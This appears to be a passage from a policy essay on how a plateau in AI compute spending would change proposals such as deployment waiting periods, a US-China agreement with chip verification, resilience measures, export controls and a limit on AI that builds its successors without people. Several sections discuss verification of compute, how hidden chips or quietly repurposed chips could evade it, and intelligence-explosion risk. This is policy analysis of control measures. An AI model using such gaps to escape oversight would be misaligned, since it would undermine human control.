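Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's takeoff model and found that the waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh reports that the company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland expects the postponement to delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

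A plateau would gain far more time than any of these measures. On the earlier estimates, an immediate plateau would delay AI reaching a one-year time horizon by two and a half to eight years. That is more than Amodei hoped to gain, but nothing would oblige developers to spend the time on alignment.

A waiting period would slow progress much less on a long plateau. At the current pace, horizons grow by 46–77% in 60 to 90 days, so a company that has to wait gives up a lot of help from its newest model. On a long plateau, they would grow by only 6–19% in that time. The rule might also seldom apply, because few new models would be significantly better than the last. When it did apply, it would still guarantee evaluators two or three months with the model.

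The other four parts of the outline depend less on speed. An evaluator inside a company can notice a skipped safety test however fast the company is growing. But the outline focuses on new models. During a plateau, developers would keep older models in use for longer, and lawmakers would need rules for retesting them as customers found new uses for them.

### An agreement between America and China

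The most ambitious of the fast-progress plans is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out as a recommendation. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to limit AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo explained its four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

- **Buy time** by preventing an intelligence explosion, so that AI improves every year at a manageable rate.
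- **Make research transparent**, so that outsiders can see how companies train their models.
- **Spread AI widely**, so that a few companies or governments do not control all of it.
- **Keep progress reversible** by agreeing to destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses.

A spending plateau would satisfy part of the first principle by accident. It would not make research more transparent, and no company would have agreed to destroy anything.

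Kokotajlo included the fourth principle because chips accumulate during a slowdown. If the deal broke down, countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute. A plateau has the same problem, since the world would have nearly 60 times as much compute after ten years of flat spending.

Companies could also end a plateau without giving notice or asking permission if lenders regained confidence or a discovery made chips more valuable. Outsiders would probably notice new data centres before they opened, because the larger ones take one to three years to build. They might not notice a developer moving existing chips from serving customers to research, which could produce a much larger model in about half a year.

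Plan A's verification system would track nearly all AI chips and put them in data centres that both countries could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop and that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* replies that many of the essential systems do not exist yet, and that each side would still have to trust the other's declarations and inspectors. A plateau would leave more time to build and test those systems.

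A plateau in spending would also make hidden chips matter for longer. Suppose a country hides 1.5% of the world's compute and adds nothing to it. Its hidden share would fall to 0.02% after five more years of boom, but only to 0.15% after five years of flat spending, which is nearly eight times as large. Both shares would be smaller if we counted chips wearing out.

Under Plan A, the two countries would push ahead in the early 2030s and pause once AI matches top human experts. Its supporters prefer this to the slowest possible progress because they worry that an agreement would eventually lapse, as New START, the American–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, did in 2026. They also expect dangerous training to become cheap enough for small groups that no inspector could find.

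These measures would make little sense if AI were unlikely to become dangerous soon. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the case for Plan A is wrong if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. One of its readers objected that slowing progress would then make the world worse for no reason. A plateau would strengthen that objection in public debate, though it would not show that later progress was safe. Even now, Plan A's developers give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

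A stricter proposal has a similar weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by America and China limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. During a plateau, fewer developers would want to exceed the limits, so complying would mean giving up less. But politicians would feel less need to sign the agreement.

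### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to adapt to AI much more slowly than its abilities improve. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides resilience measures into four groups. The first three are protecting institutions such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and preparing defences such as early warning systems. These should help however AI develops. The fourth group includes open models and competition between regulators, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

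Nearly all of this would still work if compute spending plateaued. Defences would have time to spread to hospitals and small businesses, which adopt new technology slowly. Better protection against cyberattacks and pandemics would be useful even if AI never made either much worse.

The main thing missing is a plan for AI progress suddenly speeding up again. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Chips accumulated during a plateau could make such a discontinuity more severe.

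Narayanan has since argued that a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, is a better target for regulation than a compute threshold. Amodei's speed limit is also meant to prevent such a loop. A rule against closed loops would have a purpose at any level of spending, whereas a fixed waiting period is useful mainly when each model is much better than the last.

Governments may not use the extra time well, though a plateau would remove lack of time as an excuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which requires many agencies to fund and coordinate work, and that the American federal government does this badly. Restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone. In November, *The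 missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence.

### How long laws take

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of politicians to that of Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The EU's AI Act shows how slowly laws can take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

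Going by METR's long-run trend, time horizons doubled about eight times between the proposal and the first of those duties. Other parts of the Act were slower still. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

California moved faster, though it needed two attempts. A state senator introduced an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then set out principles for regulation without endorsing any bill. In September 2025 the state passed a milder law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), which took effect in January 2026.

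The table converts these periods into doublings of the time horizon, using a doubling time of 3.6 months for the current pace and 12 to 25 months for a long plateau.

| Step | Time taken | Doublings at the current pace | Doublings on a long plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 52 months | 14 | 2–4 |
| California, from first bill to a law in effect | 23 months | 6 | 1–2 |
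| Proposed EU delay for high-risk uses | up to 16 months | 4 | about 1 |

Postponing a rule therefore does much less harm on a plateau. In 16 months, horizons would grow about 22-fold at the current pace, but only 1.6- to 2.5-fold on a long plateau.

New laws may arrive too late to benefit from this. If Amodei's November outline became law as quickly as California's rules did, it would take effect around October 2028. Many analysts expect spending to have levelled off by then, but progress might not clearly slow for another two or three years, and a speed limit would still be useful during that time. After that, lawmakers would have to decide whether to keep a rule that no longer seemed to have any effect. Repealing it would leave them unprepared for a new boom.

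A plateau might not make stronger laws easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American and international rules up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. If a plateau put developers under financial pressure, these modest laws would be more useful than they look, because they would stop companies from quietly dropping those practices.

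Pace also matters to the dispute over state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a developer's proposal to write the rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then prevent states from making their own. This would be risky in a boom, because only Congress could update the rules, though on a plateau they would stay current for longer. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. A minimum is the safer choice when nobody knows whether to expect a boom or a plateau.

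### What a tenfold lead is worth

A lead in compute can also be measured in time. If a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and its compute grows by a factor of g a year, it was at the follower's level

ln R ÷ ln g years ago

For a tenfold lead, this gives 2.30 ÷ 1.27 = 1.8 years when compute grows 3.55-fold a year, and 2.30 ÷ 0.336 = 6.8 years when it grows 1.4-fold. Slower growth therefore makes the same lead look much longer. But the follower's growth rate decides whether the lead lasts. If the follower grows by a factor of f, and f is larger than g, it catches up in

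ln R ÷ ln (f ÷ g) years

A follower that doubles its compute every year would close a tenfold gap with a leader growing 1.4-fold a year in 2.30 ÷ 0.357 = 6.5 years. The next table shows how large the same lead would be after five years.

| Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Lead after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55× (boom) | 2× | 176-fold |
| 3.55× (boom) | 1.4× | about 1,050-fold |
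| 1.4× (long plateau) | 2× | 1.7-fold |
| 1.4× (long plateau) | 1.4× | 10-fold |

Because the leader's growth would slow only gradually, the follower would actually need a little over eight years instead of six and a half.

The follower would also have to raise its spending by about 43% a year to keep doubling its compute every year, if price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year. By the time it caught up, it would be spending as much as the leader. If the leader were America's hyperscalers, at $1.1 trillion a year, the follower would have to increase its annual spending tenfold, from about $110 billion. That is possible, but whatever made American investors cautious might discourage investors elsewhere too. A country that paid for chips for strategic reasons would be more likely to keep raising its spending.

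### China and export controls

China is the most important follower. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is a 14-fold gap, and growing 14-fold takes 2.1 years in a boom and about eight on a long plateau. Two sites are weak evidence of how two countries compare, but the AI Futures Project thinks China has only around 12% of the world's AI compute.

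China is much closer to America in its models than in its data centres. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American progress, which may partly explain why the gap in models is smaller. If so, a plateau in America would also slow China.

If progress slows, the same gap in ability could put Chinese developers much further behind in time, or the gap could close quickly. At the current pace, horizons double about twice in seven months. If both countries slowed to the pace of a long plateau, Chinese developers would need two to four years to make the same two doublings. If they could instead keep improving at today's rate by copying American methods, they would catch up in eight to ten months. They would then have to slow down because there would be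 nobody left to copy.

Export controls are meant to preserve the lead over China by limiting which chips and chipmaking machines American and allied companies can sell there. Amodei wants to keep them in place while America seeks cooperation with China on safety. Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports.

Export controls would have a larger effect on who leads during a plateau than during a boom. In the table above, the leader pulls far ahead during a boom whether or not controls hold a follower to 1.4-fold growth. During a plateau, the leader keeps a tenfold advantage if controls hold the follower to that rate, and loses most of it if they don't.

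A plateau could make export controls harder to keep, because chipmakers whose American sales had stopped growing would press for permission to sell more abroad. Limits on finished chips also cannot stop China from making its own, and Horinger already uses Huawei's Ascend chips. The longer a plateau lasted, the more the outcome would depend on export limits on chipmaking machines.

A shrinking gap would also change the negotiations that Plan A depends on. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept an agreement partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The Chinese government would have less to gain from signing if it expected to catch up anyway, while the American government would have more to gain if it expected to lose its lead.

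Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest measure but doubt that they can keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at most a few months behind the best private ones. If restrictions delay the spread by only a few months, they argue, governments should focus on resilience instead. That argument is strongest in a boom, because on a plateau a gap that is now a few months could last for years, unless the developers of open models keep catching up at the current rate.

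### Whether strong models spread

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better methods and cheaper hardware keep making strong models easier to train. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. During the boom, hardware price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.3-fold, so the cost of training an equally good model falls to $1 million in about four and a half years. On a long plateau, both improve about 1.4-fold a year, and the same fall takes about ten years.

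A plateau would slow the spread of any particular AI ability, which would help defenders prepare. But when small developers gained that ability, they would be closer to the frontier, because the leaders would have advanced less in the meantime. More companies and countries could then have a model nearly as good as the best.

Developers can also catch up through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which it made while stating that it had never advocated banning open-weight models. Distillation would be more effective during a plateau because the original would not be out of date by the time the copy was ready.

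There is also a good argument that a plateau would entrench the largest owners of chips. In the chip-stock model, 58% of the world's compute is less than a year old during a boom, compared with 29% on a long plateau, so a newcomer with enough money can become important faster during a boom. A company that started buying 10% of all new chips would own about 8% of the world's compute after two years of boom, but less than 5% after two years of a long plateau. Tight credit would further entrench the largest owners, because lenders would probably cut off neoclouds before hyperscalers.

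Both arguments can be right, because having a strong model is different from being able to run it on a large scale. An open model gives a small company or a criminal group roughly the ability of the best private model on a single task, but not the chips to run a million copies. During a plateau, the danger of misuse by small groups would therefore come from many places, while the ability to automate whole industries, or AI research itself, would stay with a few chip owners. Regulators would need defences against misuse by small groups, and competition rules or inspections for the chip owners.

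### Measures that pay off at either speed

People who disagree about how fast AI will progress already support some of the same measures. Kokotajlo, Kapoor and Narayanan all favour legal protection for whistleblowers. Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and Kapoor and Narayanan want reporting requirements for harmful events. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting cost little, and the case for them does not depend on a forecast of AI progress.

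| Measure | If progress stays fast | On a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Reveal problems before the next model arrives | Reveal faults in systems that stay in use for years |
| Government testing staff | Keep up with frequent releases | Study each model in depth |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders and help with cybersecurity | Limit harm from sudden new abilities | Limit harm as strong models spread |
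| A limit on AI that builds its successors without people | Restrains an acceleration already under way | Is in place if a discovery starts one |
| Records of where AI chips are | Make an emergency agreement possible | Help governments notice the end of the plateau |

**Defences.** Resilience has support from both the AI industry and its critics. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) calls for investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever attackers get the ability. Such defences matter for open-weight models because American developers cannot recall a model that someone has already downloaded, even if a rule requires it. Screening DNA orders, for example, works whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

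The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI development, and the government's testing centre to write guidelines for periods of rapid improvement. A plateau would give officials time to rehearse those guidelines, which they would need quickly in a boom. Better intelligence would also show whether China was still expanding its AI computing after American companies had stopped.

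**Chip records.** The interview by Rodriguez and Cox puts the initial cost of Plan A's verification hardware at several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. If spending levelled off at $1.1 trillion a year and all of it went on new data centres, the recurring cost would be $1–11 billion a year. A register of chip locations would also be easier to maintain, since a smaller share of the chips would be new each year. But it would not show whether a company had switched its chips from serving customers to training a new model. To detect that, governments would need regular reports on how the largest owners use their compute, and companies would probably resist this less if they were not racing.
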